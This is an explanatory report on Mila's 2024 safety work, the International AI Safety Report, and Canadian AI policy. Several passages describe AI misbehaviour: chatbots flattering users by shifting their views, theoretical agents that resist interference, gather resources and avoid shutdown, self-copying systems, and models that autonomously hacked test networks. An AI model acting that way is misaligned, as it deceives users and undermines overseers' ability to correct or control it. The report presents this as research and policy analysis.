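# Mila in 2024: the International AI Safety Report and the growth of safety work

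## What was Mila in 2024, and how much of its work was about safety?

Mila – Quebec AI Institute is a non-profit research institute in Montréal that specialises in machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from data. It began as a group at the Université de Montréal and took its present form in 2017 as a joint venture with McGill University. Its professors hold posts at those and other Quebec universities, and their students join them at Mila. Partner companies commission projects, and the federal and Quebec governments give grants. Canada has two other national AI institutes, Amii in Edmonton and the Vector Institute in Toronto.

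In 2024, Mila's scientific director was its founder, Yoshua Bengio. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for work on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, which underlies today's AI. That year he chaired the first International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, a review of the evidence written for governments, and started a research team that later grew into the nonprofit LawZero. Although Bengio's public work was largely about safety, most of Mila's work was not.

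Bengio had spent most of his career making AI systems more capable, but his view of the risks changed in the months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. According to *Rising to the Occasion* (2024), Mila's annual Impact Report for 2023–2024, generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) had turned out better than leading researchers expected. Bengio and others concluded that AI might reach and pass human level much sooner than they had thought, and that this could bring major risks. So he turned much of his research to keeping such systems under control. By September 2023, according to Mila's previous Impact Report, he was on the UN's scientific advisory board and on an advisory board to the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce.

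Mila's figures mix several fields, so the terms need defining before anything is counted. AI safety is research on preventing serious harm from AI systems, whether through accident, misuse or a loss of human control. It includes alignment, which means getting a system to pursue what people intend. AI ethics deals with issues such as fairness, privacy, discrimination and accountability. "Responsible AI" is a looser term that usually refers to how an organisation ought to build, buy and use AI. These fields overlap. For example, a diagnostic model that fails on one group of patients is both an ethics problem and a reliability problem.

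Mila's leaders sometimes distinguished AI ethics from AI safety. In the press release *Rising to the occasion* (2024), which announced the Impact Report on 13 November, they called the institute, in one sentence, a hub for AI ethics and a leader in safety research. At other times Mila blended the two. Its invitation to a meeting for industry, *Sécurité de l'IA // AI Safety*, promised approaches to building "responsible" and "robust" systems. The meeting drew 324 people.

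### Size and money

In autumn 2024 Mila had 159 faculty members, including 37 who had joined within the year, an increase Mila put at 30%. It had 1,154 student-researchers, about seven per faculty member, and 64% of its students came from abroad. Its members had published more than 700 peer-reviewed papers since the previous October, over 150 of them at the main conferences of NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, the three big annual meetings in AI research.

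Readers can compare the years before and after using Mila's 2022–2023 Impact Report and the 2024–2025 edition, *Leading in a New Era*.

| | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty members | 124 | 159 | 197 |
| Student-researchers | – | 1,154 | 1,222 |
| Research projects | 604 | 734 | 657 |
| Peer-reviewed papers | – | 700+ | 725 |
| Industry partners | 119 | 145 | 176 |
| Start-ups in its network | – | 41 | 53 |

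In 2024 Mila advertised a 23% rise in research projects, from 599 to 734, though a year earlier it had given the first figure as 604. The next year the number fell by about a tenth. Mila then reported over 650 projects under way and wrote that its faculty "continue to be highly engaged in research", but left out the comparison with the previous year. The two editions may not count projects in exactly the same way. Still, annual reports are partly promotional, and Mila gave the percentage change in projects only when it was flattering.

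Mila's income for 2023–24 was C$55.3 million and its expenses were C$50.9 million, leaving a surplus of about C$4.5 million. Its accounts don't show how much went to safety, because they divide spending into categories such as research, computing power, industry relationships and administration, with none for safety. Mila valued its "AI adoption" activities, which help companies and public bodies use AI, at close to $20 million for the year, across 364 projects and transactions with 230 organisations. In the following year's report, it announced nearly $2 million in donations for Bengio's work on safety and public policy. The ten-to-one ratio of AI adoption to safety is only a rough guide, because the figures are from different years and compare the value of activities with donations. It also leaves out whatever the professors spent on safety from other funds.

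### The count of 30 professors and 50 researchers

The only headcount comes from Mila (2024), which announced the launch of the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute at Mila's offices on 12 November. It reported that more than 30 professors and 50 researchers were working at the "intersection of trust, security, and artificial intelligence". That is about 19% of the faculty listed in the Impact Report and, if "researchers" means students, about 4% of the student-researchers.

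Thirty professors with average-sized groups would have around 220 students between them, but Mila counted only 50 researchers working on safety. Perhaps "researchers" meant only staff or postdoctoral fellows. It seems more likely that many of the 30 professors spent part of their time on safety and most of their students worked on other things. Mila did not define the category, so neither explanation can be confirmed.

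The terms are also ambiguous. French uses one word, *sécurité*, for both safety and security, and in the bilingual title of Mila's industry meeting it stands for "safety". "Security" in the English announcement could therefore mean AI safety, protection against hackers, or both. "Trust" is broader still, and could cover privacy, fairness, explanations of model decisions, detection of fake images, software testing and robotics. AJung Moon, a Mila member, adapts the safety engineering of established industries to AI and robotics, according to McGill University's *Two McGill researchers awarded prestigious Canada CIFAR AI Chairs*. Her field still lacks widely adopted methods for evaluating a whole system before deployment. This is safety work in the ordinary sense of the word, but it is very different from studying whether a highly capable AI might escape human control.

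So the figure is not a count of alignment researchers, who must have been fewer, though it is unclear by how many. The 30 and the 50 also can't be used to tell whether safety work grew, because Mila does not seem to have published an earlier number on the same basis, and the headline research figures in its 2024–25 report include no count of safety researchers. Safety work at Mila very probably did grow in 2024, since Bengio's team was new.

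### Work outside Bengio's team

A paper from 2024 gives a better idea of what the label might cover. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) addresses a weakness in how people explain language models' decisions. A common method scores each input word by its importance to the model's answer. These scores are often convincing but wrong, and anyone who believes them will trust the model for bad reasons. The usual test is to hide the words marked as important and see whether the model does worse than when random words are hidden. But ordinary models have rarely seen text with missing words, so their performance may collapse because the input is unfamiliar, whichever words are hidden. Earlier researchers avoided this problem by retraining the model on text with missing words, which takes a lot of computation and means that they tested a different model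 from the one in use.

Madsen and colleagues changed the original training instead. While fine-tuning RoBERTa, a language model often used to classify text, they left half of each batch of examples intact and hid a random share of the words in the other half, anywhere from none to all. This taught the model to treat gaps as normal. Its performance on intact text did not drop across 16 datasets, although training was unstable in some runs of the larger version on two synthetic datasets. A statistical test gave broadly consistent support for the claim that the model no longer treated gaps as unusual input.

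They could then score nine kinds of explanation with little computation. The score is the area between two curves, one showing the model's performance as random words are hidden and the other as the words the explanation ranks as important are hidden, taken as a percentage of what an ideal explanation would achieve. On SST2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, a standard explanation based on gradients (how much the output shifts with a tiny change in the input) scored 40%, compared with 26% under the older retraining method. A method that searches directly for the most damaging order in which to hide words scored 187%. Scores above 100% are possible because hiding only the words that favour a label can push the model to the opposite answer. One gradient method scored minus 12%, which is worse than choosing words at random.

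The result is useful but fairly narrow. Madsen and colleagues concede that the comparison with the retraining method is imperfect and that their approach does not carry over directly to the kind of model behind chatbots. The paper was a "spotlight" poster at the ICML 2024 conference. In the Impact Report, Mila described it as a way of ensuring that AI models are "safe and trustworthy", which is much more than the paper shows. A model could explain itself faithfully and still do harm, although its users would have a better chance of seeing why.

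Foutse Khomh, a software engineer at Polytechnique Montréal and an associate member of Mila, approaches trust as an ordinary engineering problem. In June 2024 he took up a Canada Research Chair in trustworthy intelligent software. IVADO, a Montréal research consortium that funds another of his chairs, describes the aim in its profile *Foutse Khomh* as better theories, methods and tools for developing and testing software that includes machine learning. The profile treats bias against vulnerable groups as a quality defect. Morovati, a co-author, lists the group's 2024 papers in *Publications*. They include a study of bugs in machine-learning systems, another of the difficulties developers have with deep reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and a method for locating faults. On a slide from a later talk, *Engineering Trustworthy AI*, Khomh (2026) listed "Ethics/Alignment" as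 one of nine threats to a trustworthy system, alongside others such as coding errors, noisy labels, security vulnerabilities and legal compliance.

David Krueger, an assistant professor at the Université de Montréal and a core member of Mila, studies how alignment fails, manipulation by algorithms, and how AI systems learn and generalise. Mila's *Professor David Scott Krueger Appointed Canada CIFAR AI Chair* describes his work as aimed at reducing existential risks from AI, including human extinction, through technical research, public awareness and governance. His arrival means that concern with extreme risk at Mila did not depend on Bengio alone. The 2023–2024 Impact Report does not mention him, possibly because he had joined too recently.

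### What the rest of the institute was doing

The 2023–2024 Impact Report has 27 titled stories, excluding prizes and photo captions. Two are mainly about AI safety, and both concern Bengio's work, one on the international report and the other on his new research team. A few more touch on safety, such as those on human rights, a United Nations event and federal AI funding. The chapter on adoption and innovation has eight stories, on subjects including heating and ventilation, power-line inspection, cinema seats that move with the film, and start-ups that had together raised $52 million. Health projects appear throughout the report, including one on heart disease in women and a protein model built with the drug company Amgen. The environmental projects include Antenna, a platform for identifying insects from images. The story count reflects what Mila chose to publicize, and its researchers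 may have divided their time differently. But Mila had good reason to feature safety in a year when Bengio was chairing the international report, and it still gave most of the space to other subjects.

One of the 27 stories presents an argument for a different priority. David Rolnick, a McGill professor and core member of Mila who works on climate and biodiversity, thinks machine learning pays too much attention to general methods. *Application-Driven Innovation in Machine Learning* (Rolnick, Aspuru-Guzik and colleagues, 2024) contrasts two ways of doing research. In the usual one, researchers design an algorithm to be as general as possible and test it on a few standard benchmarks. Three of the most popular benchmarks drew 26,000 citations in 2023. In the other, researchers start from a real task, work with the people who will use the result, and judge it by what those people need. People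 mapping land from satellite images need methods that use little computing power, while ecologists identifying animals in photographs may need to know how uncertain each identification is.

Rolnick and colleagues point out that a simple, older technique beats celebrated vision models on many satellite problems. They also argue that applied work contributes to general methods. For example, researchers devised Fourier neural operators for equations of fluid flow, and others now use them on climate data and materials. Reviewers nonetheless tend to dismiss applied papers as too simple or too niche. Rolnick and colleagues support their case for the wider benefits more with well-chosen examples than with systematic comparison, and they grant that some applied work belongs in its own field's journals.

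None of this is an argument against safety research. Rolnick and colleagues note that where a system needs provable guarantees, knowledge of the particular domain may make the proof possible. Rolnick is concerned with the gap between a general algorithm and the specific task, while Bengio worries about what happens when general systems become very good at nearly every task. Mila housed both lines of work, but they compete for students and money.

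Mila made safety more visible in 2025. It opened the AI Safety studio, a small applied group whose first project concerns chatbots used by people in psychological distress, and its 2024–25 report features research on where in a model false statements originate. It also opened studios for climate and for "AI for Humanity". Hugo Larochelle, who succeeded Bengio as scientific director that September, told The Logic, a Canadian business publication, that researchers can now often get far by feeding specialised data, such as data on trees or proteins, into an existing AI system. Rolnick's programme takes a similar approach.

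By November 2026 Mila had published its 2025–26 Impact Report, under the heading *Shaping the Future of Intelligence*. The strategic priorities on its website were health, responsible AI, environment and energy, AI for science, language and image, and robotics; the list did not name safety. The federal government had also asked Mila to take on open-source AI. *Mila negotiating new federal funding after being tasked with open-source AI file* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the minister, Evan Solomon, put the backing in the tens of millions of dollars.

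## How was the international safety report made, and what did it find?

The international safety report began at the first international AI Safety Summit, which the UK government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. About 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations agreed there to support a shared review of what scientists knew about the risks of advanced AI, and Bengio became its chair. He wrote in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for the world's governments, inspired the review.

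The British government published rules for the report on 1 February 2024, and the interim version came out less than four months later, on 17 May, according to techUK's *DSIT releases the interim International Scientific Report*. (DSIT is Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.) The next summit, in Seoul, was days away. The rules called for a second version by the end of the year, but it appeared in January 2025, renamed the International AI Safety Report.

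### Who decided what

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the principles and procedures and gave most of the power to the chair, Bengio. He chose the writers and senior advisers and had the last word on scope and content, including the wording. The EU, the UN and every country represented at Bletchley each nominated a member of the Expert Advisory Panel, which advised him. The panel had to meet at least twice, and its members commented on drafts. If they could not agree, Bengio decided, and anyone who still objected to the near-final text could record a differing view in a footnote or an appendix. The rules also excluded policy recommendations.

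The climate panel works very differently. As Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, representatives of 195 governments approve its summary for policymakers line by line. Appointed scientists write the longer underlying report, relying on peer-reviewed papers, and a full cycle usually takes five to seven years. Governments that have taken part tend to accept the findings and build them into policy. But the process is slow and perhaps less candid, and critics have accused the IPCC of softening its predictions to reach a compromise.

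Bengio's team wrote the interim report in about six months. Governments could not strike out any of the text, but they had not endorsed it, and the report opens with a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the governments that supported it. The team could also use work that had not been peer reviewed, because so much AI research appears outside journals. It judged sources by its own tests of quality, such as whether they described their methods and discussed objections. Another test was whether a source had been influential, which is a doubtful sign of quality in a field with so much hype.

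Besides Bengio, three people from Mila held important posts on the interim report, DSIT's *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* (2024). Its contributor list names Sören Mindermann as scientific lead, Danielle Goldfarb as one of 16 members of the writing group, and Benjamin Prud'homme as part of the secretariat. But the lead writer, Daniel Privitera, came from the KIRA Center, and the other writers came from universities, think tanks and nonprofits in several countries. The UK government hosted the secretariat at its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, and kept the copyright. Bengio wrote in his foreword that the government had agreed to give the scientists complete independence.

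### What the interim report found

The writers covered only general-purpose AI, which can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide variety of tasks. This includes chatbots, image generators and some models used in molecular biology. They left out "narrow" AI built for a single job, such as a system that screens loan applications, except where research on it helped explain general-purpose systems. They divided the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The evidence varied a great deal within each class.

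| Class of risk | Better documented by May 2024 | Uncertain, or expected later |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Scams, fake pornographic images of real people | Sophisticated cyberattacks, help with biological weapons |
| Malfunctions | Biased decisions, products that do not work as advertised | Loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Rising energy use, research concentrated in a few countries | Large job losses, simultaneous failures across finance or healthcare |

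The few available studies on biological weapons gave no clear evidence that a chatbot helped would-be attackers more than an internet search did, and nobody had tested whether it helped with hands-on laboratory work. The evidence on persuasion was stronger. In one experiment, three rounds of conversation with an AI system reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 15–20%, and the effect lasted up to two months. The same ability could also be used to cause harm. On jobs, the report cited an estimate that general-purpose AI could affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones, either by replacing workers or by making them more productive.

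The writers used the term "cross-cutting risk factors" for conditions that make many of these risks worse at once. The technical factors were that developers could not ensure that systems behaved as intended, understood little about how the systems worked internally, and were building AI agents, which plan and act towards goals with little human direction. The social factors were that regulation might move more slowly than the technology and that competition rewards companies for releasing products early.

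The writers concluded that no known method gave strong assurance against harm from general-purpose AI, which was probably their most important judgement for policymakers. Developers mostly test a model by trying it on a range of inputs, but these spot checks can miss hazards because the model may behave differently with other users or in other settings. Developers also train models to withstand inputs designed to make them misbehave, but attackers could usually find new inputs that worked with low to moderate effort. Watermarks, which mark content as AI-made, deterred only unsophisticated users.

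The interim report also estimated the pace of development. The computation used to train the leading models ("compute") was growing about fourfold a year, and training data about 2.5-fold. Better algorithms let developers get 1.5 to 3 times as much out of the same compute each year. Hardware efficiency improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so most of the growth in compute came from companies buying more chips.

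The report projected that if those trends continued, some models would be trained by the end of 2026 with 40 to 100 times the compute of the largest models published in 2023. Fourfold annual growth for three years gives a factor of 64, which falls within that range. Training methods would meanwhile become 3 to 20 times as efficient. Multiplying the two ranges gives the equivalent of 120 to 2,000 times the compute of 2023, a wide range even assuming that the trends held. They might not hold, because good text data was running short, new chip factories take three to five years to build, and a single training site could need more power than the local grid could supply.

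### Where the experts disagreed

The 75 experts who contributed wrote that they still disagreed on questions "minor and major". One of the largest was how fast AI would improve. Some researchers saw recent gains as real growth in understanding and reasoning, and thought that much more compute, perhaps with some moderately new ideas, could bring AI to roughly human level on most mental tasks. Others thought deep learning lacked something basic, such as causal reasoning, common sense or the ability to form abstractions from a few examples. In their view, more compute would not be enough, and progress would depend on conceptual breakthroughs, which are rare and hard to predict.

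Much of this disagreement depends on what test scores mean. Scores on broad tests rose steadily as models grew, which supported the optimists about progress. But some models had seen the test answers during training, and others failed in ways no person would. For example, a model trained on the sentence "Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany" could not automatically answer "Who was the ninth Chancellor of Germany?" The report did not choose between the two camps. It noted that both could be partly right, since the systems of 2024 reasoned worse than most people but each generation did better than the last.

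The experts' other major disagreement was about loss of control, a scenario in which society can no longer meaningfully constrain an AI system, even when it is causing harm. They broadly agreed that the AI of 2024 was too limited to pose this risk. Some thought that losing control of future systems was implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it improbable but serious enough to deserve attention.

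Part of the case for worry came from observed behaviour. AI systems sometimes meet their objective as written, but in ways nobody intended. Chatbots, for example, shifted their stated views towards the user's because users rate agreement highly. More capable systems can find more such shortcuts. The rest of the case came from mathematical models of idealised agents with a goal and enough ability to plan. In these models, many agents resist interference, gather resources and avoid being switched off, because all of these help with almost any goal.

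The argument is weakest where it moves from mathematics to real systems. Most of the proofs assume a goal chosen at random, whereas developers have considerable influence over what their systems pursue. Better training had also made some recent models easier to control, even though they were more capable. The writers found only weak support for the idea that the same behaviour would appear under realistic conditions. They added that permanently losing control of a system would not necessarily be catastrophic, since computer viruses have spread almost irreversibly for decades without bringing down the internet. They did not try to settle the dispute, which they could not have done without an agreed way to estimate the probability.

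### How the snapshot has aged

The finding on hacking has become outdated the fastest. In May 2024, the writers found no substantial evidence that general-purpose AI could automate sophisticated cyber tasks. Models could break into a very insecure website but failed at attacks that required multi-step planning.

By April 2026 this was no longer true. The AI Security Institute had built a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, getting through 22 steps on average. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a harder test on a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it without human help in every completed run, while an earlier OpenAI model,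 GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Even so, Thesis9 reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and that the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. So models can now automate a sophisticated attack, at least on an unwatched network. Because the test had no defenders, it can't show whether this favours attackers over defenders, which was also a concern in the interim report. The interim report was right about the models of its time and correctly identified planning as the missing ability, but its finding was out of date in less than two years.

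The compute projection is harder to check because companies often don't publish the figures. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, lists Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5×10²⁶ operations. The interim report lists Inflection-2, at 10²⁵ operations, as the largest model of 2023 with a published figure. Grok 4 used about 50 times as much compute, which is within the projected range. But Inflection-2 was probably not the largest model of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3 Opus used 1.6×10²⁵ operations, similar to GPT-4, which came out in 2023. Grok 4 used only about 31 times that amount, which is below the projected range.

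Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes the suggestion that xAI completed a training run of 10²⁷ operations as dubious. Many leading models are much smaller. According to a LessWrong post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic has disclosed that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10²⁶ operations. A reply noted that the statement covered "most" of the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest may have used more.

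Lack of computing capacity is not the obvious explanation. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected the largest site's capacity to more than double by the end of 2026, to over 40 GPT-4-scale runs a month. At that rate, a run 100 times the size of GPT-4's would take up the whole site for less than three months. Companies seem to have found better uses for their chips than a run of that size. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins, in its summary of the 2026 edition of the international report, attributes the recent advances more to new training methods than to larger models. The writers' projection of run size was roughly right for the largest known run, but size mattered less than their emphasis on it suggested.

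### Criticism and replies

Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland was the only panel member to use the right to dissent in the interim report. He found its general tone "excessively negative". He acknowledged that the text described the future as open, but thought readers might conclude that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did. Policymakers, he thought, would then take less notice. He also called the lack of attention to human-rights assessments a significant omission and asked for more on education, democracy and regulation.

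His complaint about tone fairly describes most of the text, but the tone is largely a result of the assignment. The writers stated that they were assessing risks and ways to reduce them, and that they did not aim to cover the benefits in full. They also wrote that nothing about the future of AI was inevitable. The request on regulation was harder to meet because the writers had decided not to discuss policy interventions at all.

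Pouget and colleagues, who drew on an expert workshop held in July 2024, had broader objections to the interim report. It covered only general-purpose AI, which left out facial recognition and the algorithms that recommend content online, both of which already affect large numbers of people. It concentrated on risks, when many governments cared at least as much about benefits. Most of the countries involved were rich, and the UK had written the rules alone and given the chair full editorial control. The writers also could not use secret or company-owned data, or take public comments. Pouget and colleagues nevertheless called the report the most significant step so far towards a global understanding of the risks, and considered limits like these inevitable in such a new and urgent project.

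Bengio had answered some of this in advance, in a chair's note at the end of the interim report. He was confident that restricting the scope had been right, given the time available. He had kept companies out to avoid conflicts of interest. But he recognised that they produced much of the relevant research, and he invited them and civil-society groups to submit evidence for the next version. He also promised more on the environment and on unequal access to AI.

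He did not defend his own editorial control, which remains the most serious objection. It allowed one person with well-known views on AI risk to overrule a panel drawn from 30 countries. But the text gives little sign that he used this power to press his case. The passage on loss of control, where he might have been most tempted to do so, presents the sceptics' arguments at length and describes the risk as "highly contentious". Pouget and colleagues themselves warn that the alternative, bringing more governments into the drafting, slows the work and can dilute the findings.

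### The final report and later editions

Bengio kept his promise to widen the input. According to the UK government, the secretariat organised a review for the final report that included industry leaders and civil-society groups from around the world. The chair and writers considered all the comments and used them where they saw a need. The government also says that neither industry nor governments influenced the content. Since some outside comments evidently went in, this can only mean that outsiders had no say in the final decisions.

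PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) explains that the team added shorter "Key Updates" because the field was changing too quickly for a yearly report alone. The first, on 15 October 2025, covered developments in capabilities, and the second, on 25 November, covered risk management and technical safeguards. The series still makes no specific policy recommendations, as the Australian Government's *Second key update* (2025) notes.

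The latest full edition came out on 3 February 2026, shortly before a summit in India. More than 100 experts contributed, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists panel nominees from 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The United States, which had backed the previous edition, declined to back this one. The UK again commissioned the work, and the secretariat was still in its AI Security Institute, according to PR Newswire. Pouget and colleagues had hoped that the report would have a permanent international host, but had also advised the UK to continue until another process was in place.

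The 2026 edition has a narrower focus than the first, on emerging risks from the most advanced systems. Unlike the interim report, it includes specific scenarios and forecasts, which Trowers & Hamlins say draw on research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. These are more useful to policymakers than a statement that experts disagree, and later readers can more easily check whether they were right. Seoighe had asked for a broader focus, but the narrower one fits the advice of Pouget and colleagues, who wanted independent scientists to keep producing a yearly report on advanced AI while the UN covered a wider range of issues, including benefits. The UN now has its own scientific panel, with Bengio as a co-chair, and Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists health, education and agriculture among the subjects of the panel's first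 assessment.

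## What did Mila do in Canadian and international policy?

Mila's policy work in 2024 was mostly teaching officials and bringing people together. Bengio argued for a law, while the federal government and Parliament decided what Canada would spend and enact. These roles are easy to confuse because Bengio testified to Parliament under his Mila title, and Mila described the country's new AI safety institute as far better funded than it was.

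### The federal money and the safety institute

In April 2024, shortly before the federal budget, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced a C$2.4 billion package for AI. It included $50 million, about 2% of the total, for the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute (CAISI), according to the published breakdown (Prime Minister of Canada, 2024). When the government launched the institute that November, Mila wrote that the initiative was "backed by a $2.4 billion investment", which readers could easily take to mean that the whole sum went to safety.

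| Part of the package | C$ million |
|---|---|
| Computing power and infrastructure | 2,000 |
| Start-ups and AI adoption, through regional agencies | 200 |
| AI projects in small and medium-sized businesses | 100 |
| Retraining for workers whom AI may affect | 50 |
| AI safety institute | 50 |
| Office of the AI and Data Commissioner | 5.1 |

The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) correctly describes CAISI as one part of the larger investment and gives its budget as $50 million over five years, or $10 million a year. That is less than a fifth of Mila's income in 2023–24.

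CAISI is an office inside the federal industry department, separate from Mila. It oversees the research agenda and deals with other countries' safety institutes. Two other bodies each run a stream of the research. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that also leads the national AI strategy, funds projects led by scientists in Canada and abroad. The National Research Council, the federal government's research agency, carries out projects that the government chooses, on subjects such as cybersecurity. *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025) puts the CIFAR programme at $27 million, a little over half of CAISI's budget.

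Mila is one of three national AI institutes whose expertise CAISI draws on. Brooks (2025) reports in *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR announces council membership* that the institutes also have representatives on the council that advises CIFAR on its CAISI programme. Mila's most direct influence comes through Catherine Régis, a law professor at the Université de Montréal and an associate member of Mila. CIFAR made her co-director of the programme in December 2024, according to Mila's *Catherine Régis Appointed Co-Director of the CAISI Research Program at CIFAR* (2024). She shares the post with Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute.

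Régis and Papernot chose different priorities from Bengio's. According to Lowey, they said in a webinar that the programme would begin with known and emerging risks and leave existential risk aside for now. They also ruled out research on AI's energy use and other environmental effects, to save money for safety.

Bengio still received some of the funding. iNFOnews' *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption* lists a project of his among the programme's first ten, each worth $100,000. His project looks for the hidden reasons behind the decisions of large language models, the kind of AI that powers chatbots. Other projects aim to detect foreign interference, stop models from memorising private information in their training data, and align AI with human values, and one concerns chemistry laboratories that run themselves. The ten grants total $1 million,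 less than 4% of the CIFAR programme's money.

CAISI was quicker to take part in diplomacy. Eight days after CAISI launched, the new international network of safety institutes met for the first time, in San Francisco. CAISI co-led the discussions on AI-generated content, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2024), a briefing for the minister. Cass-Beggs had welcomed the money when the government first announced it, but wrote in *A Welcome Voice for Canada on the Future of AI* (2024) that the institute would need a clear mandate and an agile structure. CAISI may not be very agile, because its office oversees the agenda while two other organisations run the research.

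### The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

The smallest item in the package was $5.1 million for a commissioner's office to help enforce the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), which Parliament never passed. The government had introduced AIDA in June 2022 as the third part of Bill C-27. The rest of the bill dealt with privacy.

AIDA would have required companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems to reduce the risks of harm and biased results, according to the official summary in openparliament.ca's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022). It would have let the minister demand records, and would have banned making a system available if its use caused serious harm. The original bill left "high-impact" to be defined in later regulations. In November 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed amendments that listed classes of high-impact systems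 and added rules for general-purpose AI.

Bengio testified on the bill on 5 February 2024. The transcript, the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence, Number 108* (2024), lists him as Mila's scientific director, but he presented the recommendations as his own and referred members to his written submission. He told them that superhuman AI might arrive within two decades, and possibly within a few years. He supported AIDA broadly and asked for three changes:

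- Some duties should apply as soon as the law passed, because he expected enforcement to take about two years under the existing plan. Developers of systems above a certain level of capability would have to register them with the government and report their safety measures and test results.
- The high-impact list should include threats to national security and society, such as systems that criminals could easily adapt to design weapons or cyberattacks, that manipulate people as well as humans can, or that copy themselves against instructions.
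- Developers should have to demonstrate safety before a system is fully trained, and again before they release it. The bill did not seem to him to cover risks that arise so early.

The registry would have put the burden of proof on companies that could afford to spend billions of dollars building such systems. A regulator could then have used what they reported to set conditions for future permits. Bengio compared this to how governments regulate bridges, trains and drugs. He thought voluntary codes were useful as a quick first step, but said that without binding rules, responsible companies would have to cut corners to keep up with the least responsible ones.

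Rick Perkins, a Conservative member of the committee, worried that the rules for general-purpose AI went too far. A company in his district was training AI to tell scallops from surf clams, which seemed to pose little danger. Bengio replied that general-purpose systems could be the most dangerous if misused, and that stricter oversight of them would encourage companies to build much safer, specialised ones. The shellfish system is specialised, so his answer largely addressed the objection, provided that the law correctly distinguished between the two kinds of system.

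Their disagreement about timing was harder to resolve. Bengio said that an imperfect law was better than none, since regulators could adapt the rules later. Perkins replied that Parliament usually takes five to ten years to revisit a law, and that this one would let the department write the important rules without returning to Parliament. Perkins was objecting to the same flexibility that Bengio was relying on. Who was right depends on how soon one expects serious harm and how much one trusts the department.

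When a member asked what could go wrong without a law, Bengio said he expected political disinformation first and AI-assisted cyberattacks a year or two later. The AI Security Institute's 2026 tests suggest his timing on cyberattacks was about right, at least for model capabilities.

Other people connected to CAISI's later work also criticized the act. Régis, who testified beside Bengio as an individual, agreed that the law was urgent but wanted the commissioner to be independent of the industry department, because the department funded AI and would also police it. She also wanted companies to assess how their systems might affect human rights. Papernot, who had appeared the week before, did not think the act was adequate in its current form and wanted the government to consult more widely, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #107 for Industry, Science and Technology*.

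Jim Balsillie, who had helped build the phone company BlackBerry and founded the Centre for Digital Rights, made the harshest criticism on 14 February. In the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence, Number 111* (2024), he called for a "complete restart". He said the government had introduced AIDA without consulting the public and had defined harm mainly as harm to individuals, when AI can also damage groups and elections. He argued that talk of existential risk distracted people from existing harms, such as mass surveillance and discrimination in hiring and housing. He also accused the industry department of a conflict of interest, since it promoted AI and funded projects by supporters of the bill "such as Professor Bengio".

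The charge of distraction is partly fair, because none of Bengio's three changes was about surveillance or discrimination, although he began with disinformation when asked about harms. The conflict of interest was a good reason to make the commissioner independent, as Régis also wanted. It was a weaker argument against Bengio's testimony, because he asked for stricter duties than the department had proposed.

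Christelle Tessono, a technology policy researcher at the University of Toronto, made a more detailed case at the same meeting. The minister would appoint the commissioner and could dismiss them at will. Audits would happen only when the minister suspected a breach, and companies could carry them out themselves. She wanted a commissioner who could start audits, hear complaints, impose penalties and order unsafe systems off the market. She also objected that the act did not cover government institutions.

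On 24 April, 24 organisations and 34 individuals asked Champagne to separate AIDA from the privacy bill, withdraw it and redraft it after proper consultation. Signatories of OpenMedia's letter, *Joint call for AIDA to be sent back for meaningful public consultation* (2024), included Tessono, Amnesty International's English-speaking Canadian section and the Canadian Civil Liberties Association. They pointed out that the Assembly of First Nations and the Canadian Chamber of Commerce had both asked for more consultation.

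Large technology companies opposed the bill for different reasons. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft warned that it would discourage productive uses of AI, according to The Logic's *Tech giants to Ottawa* (2024). In its proposed amendments, *Canada Bill C-27 (AIDA)* (2024), Meta asked Parliament to remove one class of high-impact systems and to leave further rules on general-purpose AI to later regulations. Bengio, by contrast, had asked for the first duties for the most capable systems to take effect at once.

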